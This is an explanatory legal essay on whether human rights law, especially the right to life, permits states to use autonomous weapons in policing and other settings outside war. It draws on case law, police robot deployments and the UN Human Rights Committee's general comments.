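# Human rights law and autonomous force outside armed conflict

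## Autonomous force outside war and the law that applies to it

Human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that protect people against states, in peace and in war, including limits on when police officers, border guards and soldiers may kill. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force without further human intervention. Outside war, human rights law is the main body of international law that limits what a state may do with such a weapon. The central issue is whether the right to life allows a state to let a machine select whom to injure or kill.

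Most of the debate about autonomous weapons has concerned the battlefield. Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms treaty whose members decide by consensus. The discussions have mostly been about whether the weapons could comply with the law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL). Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, complained in 2014 that the legal debate had largely left out human rights. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, judged that his remark was still accurate ten years later.

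### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on states' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, records that some states start from the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers a weapon designed to select and engage one or more targets without needing human intervention after activation. States disagreed on whether the weapon must contain artificial intelligence. Several also wanted to exclude missile defence systems, arguing that these are defensive and follow fixed rules.

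The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, reached a provisional definition of these weapons in December 2025. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Two clarifications in the draft matter for policing. A weapon still counts if it only injures people or damages things, so a drone that fired a Taser on its own would be covered despite the word "lethal" in the name. A weapon also counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand.

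According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained at the group's 2026 session how far this second clarification goes. A system remains an autonomous weapon if a person names only a category of targets and the system determines which members of the category to engage. For example, an officer who instructs a drone to disable anyone holding a rifle in a certain street has left the choice of person to the drone. If the officer instead marks one man on a screen and orders the drone to strike him, the officer has picked the target. A difficulty remains if the drone takes several minutes to arrive and the man has put the rifle down by then.

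A remotely controlled weapon, such as an armed drone with a pilot at a console, is operated from a distance by a person who decides on each use of force. Heyns (2017) described the step from remote control to autonomy as a further stage of depersonalisation. Remote control already removes the person physically from the place where the force lands. With an autonomous weapon the person is "psychologically" absent as well, because nobody decides on the spot to direct and open fire. Autonomy in movement does not have this effect, so a drone that finds its own way to a building and then waits for an officer's order to fire is still, for legal purposes, a remotely controlled weapon.

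Some software only recommends a target and leaves the decision to use force to people. In 2025 police in Nottinghamshire, England, planned a three-month trial of a robot dog with a camera that detects handguns, knives, baseball bats and hammers, according to Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics*. The software flags an object, and people decide how to respond. An officer watches the robot's other cameras remotely and can speak to a suspect through its loudspeaker. Such a system differs from an autonomous weapon only as long as people really do decide. Several states told the Secretary-General that nominal human input, meaning input that does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages its target, is not sufficient. An officer who has two seconds to approve each alert, and approves all of them, comes close to giving only nominal input.

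A simple automatic device, such as a spring gun, is harder to distinguish from an autonomous weapon than it looks. A spring gun is a firearm rigged to a wire, and it shoots whoever touches the wire. As with an autonomous weapon, nobody chooses the victim at the time. The device does not "identify" or "select" in the sense of the Geneva draft, because it compares nothing with a description of a target. However, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which very nearly describes a tripwire. The resemblance is useful to lawyers because spring guns and similar traps are old, and the law on them has had time to develop.

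### Two bodies of law

Human rights law applies at all times. The law of war applies only in armed conflict, meaning fighting between states or protracted fighting that involves an organised armed group, and it applies alongside human rights law. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that the protection of human rights treaties continues in armed conflict, except where a state has validly suspended some of its obligations (quoted in Gomes Beirão and Wouters). During a conflict, some rights may fall under one body of law, some under the other, and some under both.

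The law of war and human rights law permit very different uses of force. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter for being one, even if the fighter is asleep. The soldier must tell fighters from civilians, must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions. Outside war, a police officer may not kill someone for belonging to a group, and may use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury that no lesser means would stop. Proportionality protects bystanders under the law of war, but under human rights law it also protects the person the officer is aiming at, because the force must not exceed what the threat calls for.

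Where human rights law and the law of war both apply, courts interpret the right to life in light of the law of war, so a killing that complies with the law of war is not normally an arbitrary deprivation of life. Outside armed conflict, only the stricter police standard applies.

Gomes Beirão and Wouters point out that international humanitarian law (IHL) does not apply outside armed conflict, so any rules states create within it at the Geneva talks would not cover police forces or private security guards. The December 2025 draft largely supports their point. It refers repeatedly to IHL and in several places to international law in general, but it never mentions human rights law. A treaty is not close either, since the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

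All the main human rights treaties protect the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), which has the widest reach, forbids arbitrary deprivation of life in article 6. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors compliance with the Covenant. Article 4 of the American Convention on Human Rights and article 4 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights use almost the same words as article 6. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights instead forbids intentional killing and lists exceptions, including force that is absolutely necessary to defend a person from unlawful violence.

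Each treaty binds the states that have joined it. Haiti is a party to both the Covenant and the American Convention. The United States is a party to the Covenant but has never ratified the American Convention. A state is responsible for its police, border guards and soldiers, and for contractors who use force on its behalf. A weapon's manufacturer is not a party to these treaties and a machine cannot owe duties, so the legal question always concerns the state that put the weapon into service.

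### What security forces use now

The largest current use of armed machines outside a conventional war is in Haiti, where the government is fighting gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Since March 2025, security forces and private contractors have attacked the gangs with quadcopter drones that carry explosives. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, counted at least 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, which killed 1,243 people and injured 738, according to News Americas Now's *Is Haiti Becoming The Caribbean's First Drone War Zone?* (2026). The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to any criminal group. The UN human rights office also counted 60 dead with no gang affiliation over almost the same period, according to figures reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). The strikes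 have continued, and in November 2026 the prime minister confirmed that Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum, had died during operations that involved explosive drones, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026).

Operators watch live video from the drones and control the strikes remotely, so a person still decides to attack. It is less clear who that person is. The UN's office in Haiti attributes the strikes to a "Task Force" that the prime minister set up with the support of Vectus Global, a private military company. Amnesty International's statement on the drone attacks, *Haiti*, called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Small Wars Journal adds that a separate international force in the country works under different rules of engagement.

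The UN does not consider the strikes lawful, even though humans control the drones. A spokesperson for its human rights office said that some or even most of the strikes could be described as targeted killings, because the force was apparently deliberate and aimed at individuals "specifically identified in advance" (UNOG Newsroom, *Haiti UN Human Rights report*). Human Rights Watch also reviewed videos in which the targets did not appear to be doing anything violent when the drone struck. Under the policing standard, those facts alone would be a serious problem, whether a person or a machine had picked the target. Haiti is therefore good evidence that states will use explosive drones in policing and that bystanders will be among the victims, but poor evidence about autonomy itself.

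Police forces elsewhere have been more cautious. The New York City Police Department's February 2026 policy, *Remote Controlled Robots*, requires trained officers to operate its robot dog, "Digidog", and two other ground robots manually, to stay at the scene and to keep continuous control. The robots carry no weapons, and the policy forbids using them for crowd control, routine patrol or immobilising a suspect. In Sacramento County, California, an officer flew a drone into a house and, controlling it throughout, used a magnet on it to pull a knife out of a suspect's hand. In *Robot Police Officers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called this a small step towards robot police.

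American police have killed with a robot at least once, in Dallas in 2016, when officers used a remotely controlled robot to deliver an explosive to a gunman. Gomes Beirão and Wouters describe this as an improvised response to extreme danger, not the product of a policy. In late 2022 San Francisco considered a policy that would have let its police send in a robot with an explosive charge. The police department said that only the chief or one of two named deputies could authorise this. Police Magazine reported that city officials approved the idea, then prohibited it about a week later under pressure from activists.

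The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote after the Dallas killing that the choice of weapon generally makes no legal difference under the US Constitution. The same test applies whether police use a remote-controlled robot, a pistol or a fist, and it includes whether the person posed an imminent threat to others. That seems right for Dallas, where officers on the scene had assessed the threat before they used the robot. The reasoning is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because there may be no officer who assessed the threat.

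Guns at fences and checkpoints are an older development. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted turrets over a checkpoint in Hebron and over the al-Aroub refugee camp, both in the occupied West Bank. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target, and a remote soldier gives the order to fire. South Korea has tested a sentry gun beside the Demilitarized Zone, the SGR-A1, that can detect and track an intruder unaided. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without an operator's approval. Both are borderline examples of force outside armed conflict, because the law of war applies under occupation and the Korean War ended only in an armistice.

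In all these cases, except possibly the Korean gun, a person decides to fire. Armies do have weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) names Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx, both of which shoot down incoming missiles, as existing systems with some autonomy. Autonomous force against people in ordinary law enforcement is still a forecast. The ICRC sees it as a risk if armies develop autonomous weapons against people, and thinks their use in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law. Human Rights Watch thinks it is already apparent that police will use such weapons.

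The forecast is plausible, mainly because remotely controlled machines have already spread from armies to police forces. The usual case for police robots is that they keep officers out of danger, and Gomes Beirão and Wouters note that this applies equally to autonomous ones. Autonomous robots also react faster than a human pilot can. Gomes Beirão and Wouters expect that states may be especially willing to start with less-lethal weapons such as Tasers and tear gas, which are less controversial but can still kill. However, San Francisco's reversal and New York's ban on weapons suggest that public resistance can stop even remotely controlled armed robots.

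### Three questions

Whether human rights law permits autonomous force outside war depends on what the right to life requires of a state before it kills someone, and on whether a machine can meet those requirements or they demand a human decision however well the machine performs. It also depends on whether the state owes a duty under that right to the person killed.

Not every case raises all of them. If a police drone killed a man in the state's own capital, nobody would seriously dispute that the state had to respect his right to life, so the argument would be about the first two. A gun that fires across a border fence, or a drone that strikes a suspect in another country, also raises the third, because some governments, including the United States, have long denied that the Covenant protects people outside a state's own territory.

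## When the state may take a life

Article 6 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary" killing without listing the situations in which a state may kill, so the Human Rights Committee has had to interpret that word. The Committee's fullest answer is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. General comments are the Committee's published interpretations of Covenant rights, and they are influential but do not bind states by themselves.

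Police forces also have an older and more practical text, the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), adopted at a UN crime congress in Havana. It is not a treaty either, but the Committee expects police operations to comply with it. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention, has used it to interpret the right to life. Both texts also cover soldiers who do police work.

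Together, the texts require a killing to have a basis in law and to protect life. The force must be proportionate, strictly necessary, and a last resort against an imminent threat. Officers must normally give a warning, their superiors must plan operations to avoid deaths, and the state must not discriminate. Both texts assume a human officer, and lawyers dispute whether software could apply the same test.

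### A basis in law

A state's law must set out in advance the grounds for taking life, precisely enough to prevent broad or arbitrary killing. A killing that complies with national law can still violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if it is arbitrary. The UN Human Rights Committee counts injustice, unpredictability and a lack of due process as elements of arbitrariness, along with a lack of necessity or proportionality.

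The Committee reached that result in *Suárez de Guerrero v. Colombia* (1982). In April 1978 police in Bogotá raided a house where they believed guerrillas were holding a kidnapped former ambassador. He was not there, so the officers hid inside and waited for the kidnappers. Seven people arrived at intervals. The police shot each of them, and all seven died. The police first said that the victims had resisted arrest and that some had fired weapons. Forensic tests showed that none had fired a shot and that the police had shot them all at point-blank range. Several of the bullets hit María Fanny Suárez de Guerrero after she had died of a heart attack. The investigation never showed that any of the seven was a kidnapper.

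Colombia was under a state of siege at the time. An emergency decree gave police officers a defence to criminal charges if they had acted in an operation against kidnapping, extortion or drug trafficking, and a military tribunal relied on it to acquit all eleven officers. The Committee found that the killing was arbitrary. The police had given no warning and no chance to surrender or explain, and there was no evidence that they had needed to shoot to defend anyone or to make an arrest. The decree itself also failed to protect the right to life, because it excused such killings. The state of siege was no defence, since states cannot suspend article 6 even in an emergency.

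The Committee also objected that the victims were "no more than suspects" and that killing them had deprived them of due process. Suspicion of even a serious crime does not justify killing.

### Necessity and proportionality

Under the general comment's basic standard, police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The comment adds a narrower rule for deliberate killing, under which an officer may fire a shot that could kill to prevent a serious injury, but may intentionally take a life only to protect life. This rule applies to killing "by any means", so it covers explosive drones, which are hard to use without intending to kill.

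The Committee's most detailed list of conditions for using force covers private people defending themselves or others. They must have exhausted the alternatives or found them inadequate, use no more force than the threat requires, and direct it only at the attacker. It would be strange if trained officers had more freedom to use force. The Basic Principles likewise tell officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and to use force only if other means are ineffective or hold no promise of working.

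Shooting is unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, if talking, waiting or a Taser would end the danger. Even when nothing else would work, shooting can still be unlawful if it is disproportionate to what is at stake.

The clearest example is the European Court's 2005 judgment in *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria*. Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov, conscripts in an army construction unit, were serving short sentences for non-violent offences when they escaped by walking away from their place of work. Military police found them in a small village in the middle of the day. Both were unarmed, and the officers must have known they were not dangerous. When the two men ran, a major killed them with an automatic rifle, although he was also carrying a handgun.

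The Court noted that the officers had a jeep and could probably have found the two absconding conscripts again, but its ruling did not depend on this, since letting them escape was a smaller harm than killing them. Police may not use potentially lethal force to arrest someone they know poses no threat to life or limb and do not suspect of a violent offence, even if he will otherwise escape.

The Court also condemned the regulations behind the shooting, which allowed military police to shoot any fugitive soldier who did not surrender after a shout and a shot in the air, however minor his offence. The regulations were unpublished and did not require officers to assess the threat. According to the Council of Europe's *Nachova and others v. Bulgaria*, Bulgaria reformed its gun laws after the case.

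### Warning, planning and discrimination

Before firing, officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond. Principle 10 of the Basic Principles allows exceptions if a warning would unduly endanger the officers, risk death or serious harm to others, or clearly be pointless. A warning does not make an unnecessary shooting lawful. The Court found the Bulgarian regulations fundamentally deficient even though they required a warning.

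The duty to plan means that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody who fired did anything wrong. The leading case is the European Court's 1995 judgment in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*. In March 1988 soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces unit, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The authorities had advance warning of a bomb attack. The soldiers' superiors had told them that there was a bomb in a parked car, that any of the three suspects could set it off by pressing a button, and that the suspects would probably do so if challenged. The suspects made movements that looked threatening, and the soldiers shot them at close range, hitting one sixteen times. The three turned out to have no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

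All the judges accepted that the soldiers had not violated the right to life by acting on what they had been told. But the Court found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated it in how the authorities ran the operation. The authorities had the suspects' photographs, knew their names and aliases, and believed they were on a bombing mission, yet let them cross the border. A soldier had looked at the car from the outside, thought its aerial looked out of place, and reported a suspected bomb. The men who fired were told there definitely was one. Because these men were trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead, their superiors should have been especially careful about what they told them.

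The nine dissenting judges thought that the majority was judging with hindsight. In their view, suspects arrested at the border might have been released for lack of evidence and left free to try again, knowing that the authorities were watching. They thought it was reasonable to plan for the worst because there might be a large bomb in the centre of Gibraltar. An inquest jury had also found the killings lawful by nine votes to two. The case was close on the facts, but the dissenters accepted that a court should assess the planning, and that principle is now well established. In *Nachova* the Court faulted Bulgaria for sending heavily armed officers without any discussion of whether the fugitives were dangerous.

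The general comment sets out what this requires of states. Before anyone fires, they must have legislation that controls lethal force, provide training, plan operations to minimise the risk to life, and supply less-lethal equipment to officers who police crowds. Afterwards, they must report and investigate deaths.

Discrimination can also make a killing arbitrary. The Committee holds that the right to life belongs to everyone "without distinction of any kind", and that a killing which violates another Covenant right is generally arbitrary. The Covenant forbids discrimination, so police violate the right to life if they shoot someone they would have spared had his ethnicity been different. Such a motive is difficult to prove. Angelov and Petkov were Roma, and an aunt of one of them said that the major had shouted that he would "get all the Gypsies". The Court did not find that racism had caused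 the shooting, but it held that Bulgaria had violated the ban on discrimination by failing to investigate whether it had.

### When an officer is mistaken

In *McCann* the Court also set the standard for officers who kill because of a mistake. Force may be justified if the officer honestly believed, "for good reasons", that it was necessary, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The Court thought a stricter rule would place an unrealistic burden on officers and perhaps endanger their lives or other people's.

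The words "for good reasons" could mean that a reasonable outsider would have made the same mistake, or only that the officer had reasons that seemed good to him. The Court chose the second reading in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016). The case concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police shot dead on the London Underground in July 2005 after mistaking him for a terrorist suspect. His cousin complained that prosecutors had refused to charge anyone. The Court said that it looks at events from the officer's position, and that reasonableness is only a factor in deciding whether the belief was honest. It had never found a violation where it accepted that an officer honestly believed force was necessary but thought the reasons for that belief inadequate. It therefore saw no fault in the British test for prosecution and, according to the Council of Europe's *Grand Chamber judgment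 Armani Da Silva v the United Kingdom*, found that the authorities had met their duty to investigate.

Critics think that this protects life too weakly. Fiona Leverick, in *Is English self-defence law incompatible with Article 2 of the ECHR?*, argued before the 2016 judgment that English law violates the Convention because it allows a plea of self-defence based on an honest but unreasonable mistake. Wang (2018), in *The Police Are Innocent as Long as They Honestly Believe*, regards the judgment as a step back from *McCann*. She notes that the United States, Singapore and France all require the belief to be reasonable. English civil law does too, so a police force may have to pay damages for a mistake that is not a crime.

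One reply to the critics is that the officer's reasons still count as evidence. Under the ruling, as the Law Gazette's *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom* summarises it, a belief without subjectively good reasons is unlikely to be accepted as honest. Another reply is that the state may be responsible for whatever misled the officer, as it was in Gibraltar. Even so, the critics seem to have the better argument when the case is against the state. There are good reasons not to convict someone of murder over an honest mistake made in seconds. But the European Court does not decide whether officers are guilty of crimes, as it said in *McCann*, and the same leniency towards a state leaves the family of an innocent person with less protection.

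### Does the wording of the treaty matter?

The European Convention looks more permissive than the Covenant. Besides the defence of a person from unlawful violence, article 2 allows "absolutely necessary" force to make a lawful arrest, prevent an escape, or put down a riot or insurrection. Read alone, the exception for arrests would let police shoot a fleeing thief. The Court rejected that reading by requiring force to be strictly proportionate to its purpose, and ruled against Bulgaria on that ground. The Basic Principles allow firearms against a violent crowd only under the conditions that apply elsewhere.

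All three cases would probably have ended the same way under the other treaty. The Committee says that police may not use potentially lethal force to stop an escaping convict who poses no serious and imminent threat, a rule that covers Angelov and Petkov. The European Court would readily have condemned the Bogotá ambush. *McCann* is the least certain because the vote was close, but the Committee now also requires careful planning.

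The rules may give different results for a fugitive who has been violent but is not about to hurt anyone. Suppose a man who committed a murder last week is running from the police across an empty field. Under the general comment, the police may not use potentially lethal force unless he poses an imminent threat. The rule in *Nachova* protects fugitives who are harmless and not suspected of a violent offence, so it does not settle his case. Principle 9 of the Basic Principles permits police to use firearms to arrest someone who presents a grave threat to life and resists, or to prevent his escape, but does not expressly require the threat to be imminent. The Committee's rule is the clearest and strictest, and a state that has joined both treaties has to satisfy both.

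The Covenant's wording is also broader in one respect, because arbitrariness includes injustice and unpredictability, which the Convention's list of purposes does not mention. The argument that it is wrong for a machine to kill, however accurate it is, is therefore easier to make under the Covenant.

### Less-lethal weapons

Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets, are meant to stop people without killing them. The Basic Principles encourage states to develop such weapons to give officers an alternative to guns. Under the Principles, states should also evaluate these weapons carefully to limit the danger to bystanders, and control their use.

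The Committee says states should have less-lethal weapons independently tested and should monitor their effect on the right to life. Only officers with appropriate training may use them, and only if less harmful measures have failed or would clearly fail. Police should not use them on crowds that they can manage by gentler means, especially at peaceful assemblies. The UN published separate guidance on these weapons in 2020.

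The main difference from the rules on firearms is that police do not have to face an imminent threat of death or serious injury before using a Taser. They may be able to use one on a man who is about to punch someone, if milder means would not stop him, although they could not shoot him. Necessity and proportionality still apply, so they could not use one just because he was slow to obey. The circumstances matter as much as the type of weapon. A Taser fired at someone standing on a roof could easily kill him by making him fall, so it would be sensible to treat that as potentially lethal force.

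### A man with a knife

A man with a kitchen knife is standing ten metres from a police officer. She has a pistol and a Taser, and her car is beside her. If he ran at five metres a second, he would reach her in two seconds.

First, the law she acts under must limit shooting to the protection of life. A rule that let her shoot anyone who failed to drop a weapon on command would have the same defect as the Bulgarian regulations. Her aim must also be to protect someone. She may not shoot him to punish him for an earlier stabbing, or because arresting him would be difficult. If he is holding the knife to his own throat and threatening nobody else, shooting him cannot serve that aim.

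If he is standing still and nobody is near him, the threat is probably not imminent. That changes if he starts to run at her, or if a child is within his reach. Distance alone does not determine whether the threat is imminent, because a charging man can cover ten metres much faster than one who is swaying on his feet.

She must then consider alternatives to shooting, such as getting behind the car, continuing to talk or waiting for colleagues with shields. If he comes forward slowly, she may have time to use the Taser. If he charges, she may have no time for any of this, and the law does not require her to let herself be stabbed. Her response must also be proportionate, so she could not shoot a man waving a stick that could only bruise her, even if she had no other way to stop him. Once he has fallen and dropped the knife, the threat is over, and she must stop firing and get him medical help.

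A police officer facing a man with a knife should identify herself as police, say that she will shoot, and give him time to put the knife down. If he is already running at her, she can skip the warning. If she would have waited longer with a man of a different ethnicity, the shooting may be discriminatory even if the danger was real.

Her superiors' conduct matters too. If the force gave her a pistol but no Taser and no training in dealing with people in a mental health crisis, those failures may have made the shooting unavoidable. If a caller reported only an argument but the control room told her that the man had just stabbed someone, the state made the same kind of mistake as in Gibraltar.

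If the knife turns out to be a phone but the officer honestly believed that it was a knife and that the man was attacking her, the European Court would probably not find that her shot in itself violated the right to life. The state could still be responsible if she believed this because of a false report from the control room.

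## What the Human Rights Committee has said about autonomous weapons

The Human Rights Committee has dealt with autonomous weapons directly in two of its general comments. It gave them part of a paragraph in General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, where it said that states should not use them without first establishing that their use complies with that right. A sentence in General Comment 37 (2020), on the right of peaceful assembly, rules out lethal autonomous weapons altogether, but only for policing assemblies such as demonstrations.

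### The wording of paragraph 65

In paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons "must always consider their impact on the right to life". It gives autonomous weapons as an example, saying that the development of systems "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should not develop and operate such systems, in war or in peace, "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other relevant international law.

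The Committee did not define the weapons it meant. Its words about compassion and judgement could describe all autonomous weapons or only those that lack these qualities. On the narrower reading, a manufacturer might argue that its system judges well enough to fall outside the paragraph. The broader reading is more natural, because no machine has human compassion, however well it judges, and because members deliberately chose a wide term for the weapons. The paragraph is not limited to weapons that fire at people, so it also covers a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself. A navy could usually show much more easily that such a gun is lawful.

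The Committee uses "must" for the duty to consider the right to life, but "should" in its conclusion. A government could therefore argue that the Committee has advised it against using these weapons without proof, and has not declared such use unlawful. But if the weapon kills someone arbitrarily, the state violates article 6 regardless of the Committee's wording.

Because of the words "in times of peace", the paragraph also covers police forces and border guards. In war, a state will mostly prove that a weapon conforms with article 6 by proving that it conforms with the law of war. In peacetime, the state has to show that the weapon would meet the stricter police standard, which a weapon that is lawful in war could fail to meet.

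The phrase "unless it has been established" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. Suppose a city's police force buys a drone that can shoot a gunman without an officer's approval. Normally a critic would have to explain which rule the drone breaks, but under paragraph 65 the force should not use it until there is evidence that it would fire only when the law allows. The force could not justify using the drone by arguing that no treaty forbids autonomous weapons or that nothing has gone wrong yet.

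However, the Committee did not say who has to establish this, to whom, or how convincingly. Its footnote to the opening duty cites article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which states review their own new weapons. A government could run its own tests in private and announce that the drone had passed. But the Committee asks for independent testing of less-lethal weapons. Making a Taser autonomous would hardly exempt police from that requirement, and it would make little sense to set a lower standard for a machine that fires bullets.

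### How members agreed on the wording

The Committee worked on General Comment 36 for more than three years, and members disagreed about its paragraph on autonomous weapons from early on. The first drafts were mainly about war. In July 2016 the text referred to "lethal autonomous robotics" for military operations (UN Geneva, 2016). That month the drafters added a reference to peacetime. Yuval Shany, who was in charge of the draft, gave the previous week's robot killing in Dallas as the reason, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3296th meeting* (2016). The killing helped to bring policing into the paragraph, although officers had controlled the robot remotely and it was not an autonomous weapon. Members could not agree on the paragraph's last sentence and put it in square brackets.

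The Committee returned to the subject on 3 April 2018, after many states and campaign groups had sent in comments. Some states had objected that new weapons were a matter for the law of war, and so not for the Committee. Shany replied that the Committee was concerned with weapons that affect the right to life (UN Human Rights Committee, *Summary record of the 3481st meeting*, 2018). The states' objection cannot cover policing, because the law of war does not apply there.

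Other comments had asked the Committee to say that states should never deploy fully autonomous weapons. Shany refused, because he did not believe that such weapons were by definition less compatible with the right to life than the weapons people use on the battlefield. He said later in the meeting that machines lack compassion, but also lack the fear and hatred that sometimes lead people to commit war crimes. He added that they could sometimes be more precise than traditional weapons, and that in many areas their judgement was no worse than a human's.

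Olivier de Frouville thought that a weapon that worked without any significant human intervention, and whose consequences nobody could calculate, would in practice be incompatible with article 6. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues Discussion on Draft General Comment* (2018), a press summary of the same meeting, attributes a stronger phrase, "absolutely incompatible", to unnamed members. De Frouville was nevertheless among the most cautious about what the Committee should publish. He said that it had no experience of the subject, and that it should delete the last sentence and only note that these weapons raised complicated problems.

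His point about extreme systems led the Committee to drop the word "fully" from Shany's proposed term, "fully autonomous weapons systems". Sarah Cleveland said that using the term in that paragraph might suggest that such systems could eventually satisfy the law, and she preferred "autonomous weapons systems". Shany agreed, but because the shorter term covered more weapons. The change does not really remove Cleveland's difficulty. The wider term still includes fully autonomous weapons, so the condition in that paragraph's last sentence applies to them too, and a reader can still infer that they might one day meet it.

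That last sentence is also based on a proposal by Cleveland. Shany had wanted to say that states should not use the weapons without a "normative framework" that clearly ensured their use was lawful. Several members feared this would imply that no law yet governed the weapons. Cleveland suggested instead that the weapons "must not be put into operation" until it had been established that their use conformed with article 6. Mauro Politi objected that this suggested a legal framework would soon exist, and Shany changed "until" to "unless".

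Shany also said that the Committee could use "must" only if it dropped the reference to developing weapons. Cleveland answered that "must" was stronger and would cover development by implication, since a state could not operate a weapon without first establishing that it was lawful. The version that Shany read out at the end of the meeting kept the reference to development and used "should". It also kept Cleveland's phrase "relevant norms", which she had chosen over "existing norms" to leave room for new rules. Under that wording, a weapon would also have to comply with any treaty that states later agree on autonomous weapons.

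The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was reluctant to keep the sentence. He thought that general comments should codify the interpretations the Committee had reached in its cases, not set new standards. Christof Heyns, who had by then joined the Committee, replied that the sentence only reaffirmed that states must use autonomous weapons in line with international law. Heyns was right that the duty to comply with article 6 is old, but the advice to hold a weapon back until somebody has proved compliance is newer and does not appear in the Covenant. The Committee's footnote to the sentence cites only a 2013 report that Heyns wrote as special rapporteur, which called for national moratoria on the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. The Committee did not go that far, since under paragraph 65 a state could proceed without a new treaty if it could show compliance.

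Members adopted the paragraph two days later, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment*. Under the 3 April version, states should not develop "or" operate the weapons without proof. The published text has "and" instead, which, read literally, leaves a state free to develop a weapon it never uses. The change hardly matters for policing, because the danger to the public comes from the weapons' use.

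The Committee adopted General Comment 36 as a whole by consensus on 30 October 2018 (UN Human Rights Committee, *Summary record of the 3561st meeting*, 2018). The members knew that some groups wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons, and Heyns told them that the idea did not attract a consensus. This history complicates any reading of the comment as a finding that autonomous weapons are already unlawful.

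### The ban at assemblies

Two years later, in paragraph 95 of *General comment No. 37* (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee took a much firmer position on weapons used to police assemblies, which include marches, sit-ins and vigils as well as political demonstrations. It says police should use remotely controlled weapons there "only with great caution", and the state is fully responsible for them. Fully autonomous weapons systems "shall never be used", meaning systems that can use lethal force against participants "without meaningful human intervention once a system has been deployed".

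The ban depends on what a system can do, so flying an armed drone over a march with permission to fire by itself breaches the ban even if the drone never shoots. Human decisions before deployment, such as programming the drone or approving a description of its targets, do not count as intervention. The Committee did not explain how much intervention is "meaningful". The ban probably also covers a demonstration that has turned into a riot, because it refers to "an assembly" without specifying a peaceful one, and the comment elsewhere uses "assembly" for a gathering that is no longer peaceful.

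In November 2019 an earlier draft went further, covering systems that could use "lethal or less-lethal force", according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019). Heyns, who was in charge of this comment, had added the word "meaningful". At the meeting Vasilka Sancin proposed replacing "should never be used" with "shall never be used", and Heyns accepted. The Committee provisionally adopted the paragraph in that form. The full comment it adopted in July 2020 omitted the words "or less-lethal".

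As a result, the ban does not mention drones that fire tear gas or Tasers at protesters on their own. Gomes Beirão and Wouters expect states to start with these weapons. Other paragraphs of the comment close part of the gap. Only an authorised official may order police to disperse a peaceful assembly, so a machine could not lawfully make that decision. Police may use tear gas only as a last resort, after giving a spoken warning and enough time for people to leave. The Committee also applies the threshold for firearms to rubber-coated metal bullets, so it is reasonable to treat a machine that fires them as using lethal force.

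The hardest case is a drone that stuns a man in a crowd who is about to throw a stone at someone's head. The ban on lethal systems probably does not cover it. The state would still have to show that the drone had warned him if possible, that nothing milder would have worked, and that somebody was accountable for the shot, since the comment requires accountability "for each use of force". It is also unclear whether paragraph 65 covers the drone, because article 6 protects life and the state would argue that a Taser is not meant to kill.

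General Comment 37 does not explain why assemblies need a flat ban when General Comment 36 sets only a condition. Its footnote cites a 2016 report on the management of assemblies by two UN special rapporteurs, one of whom was Heyns. At the 2019 meeting, he raised the problem of accountability, asking who should answer for a robot's mistaken decision. That concern is just as strong when police confront one person at home, so it does not explain the difference.

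Other features of assemblies better explain the ban on autonomous weapons there. The Committee says firearms are "not an appropriate tool" for policing assemblies, and allows officers to shoot only at particular individuals who meet the usual test of an imminent threat. A wrong shot in a crowd is likely to hit someone else, and may start a stampede. Banning autonomous guns at demonstrations therefore prevents very few lawful uses of them. The Committee also worries that surveillance discourages people from taking part in assemblies, and a machine that can fire on its own would presumably discourage many more.

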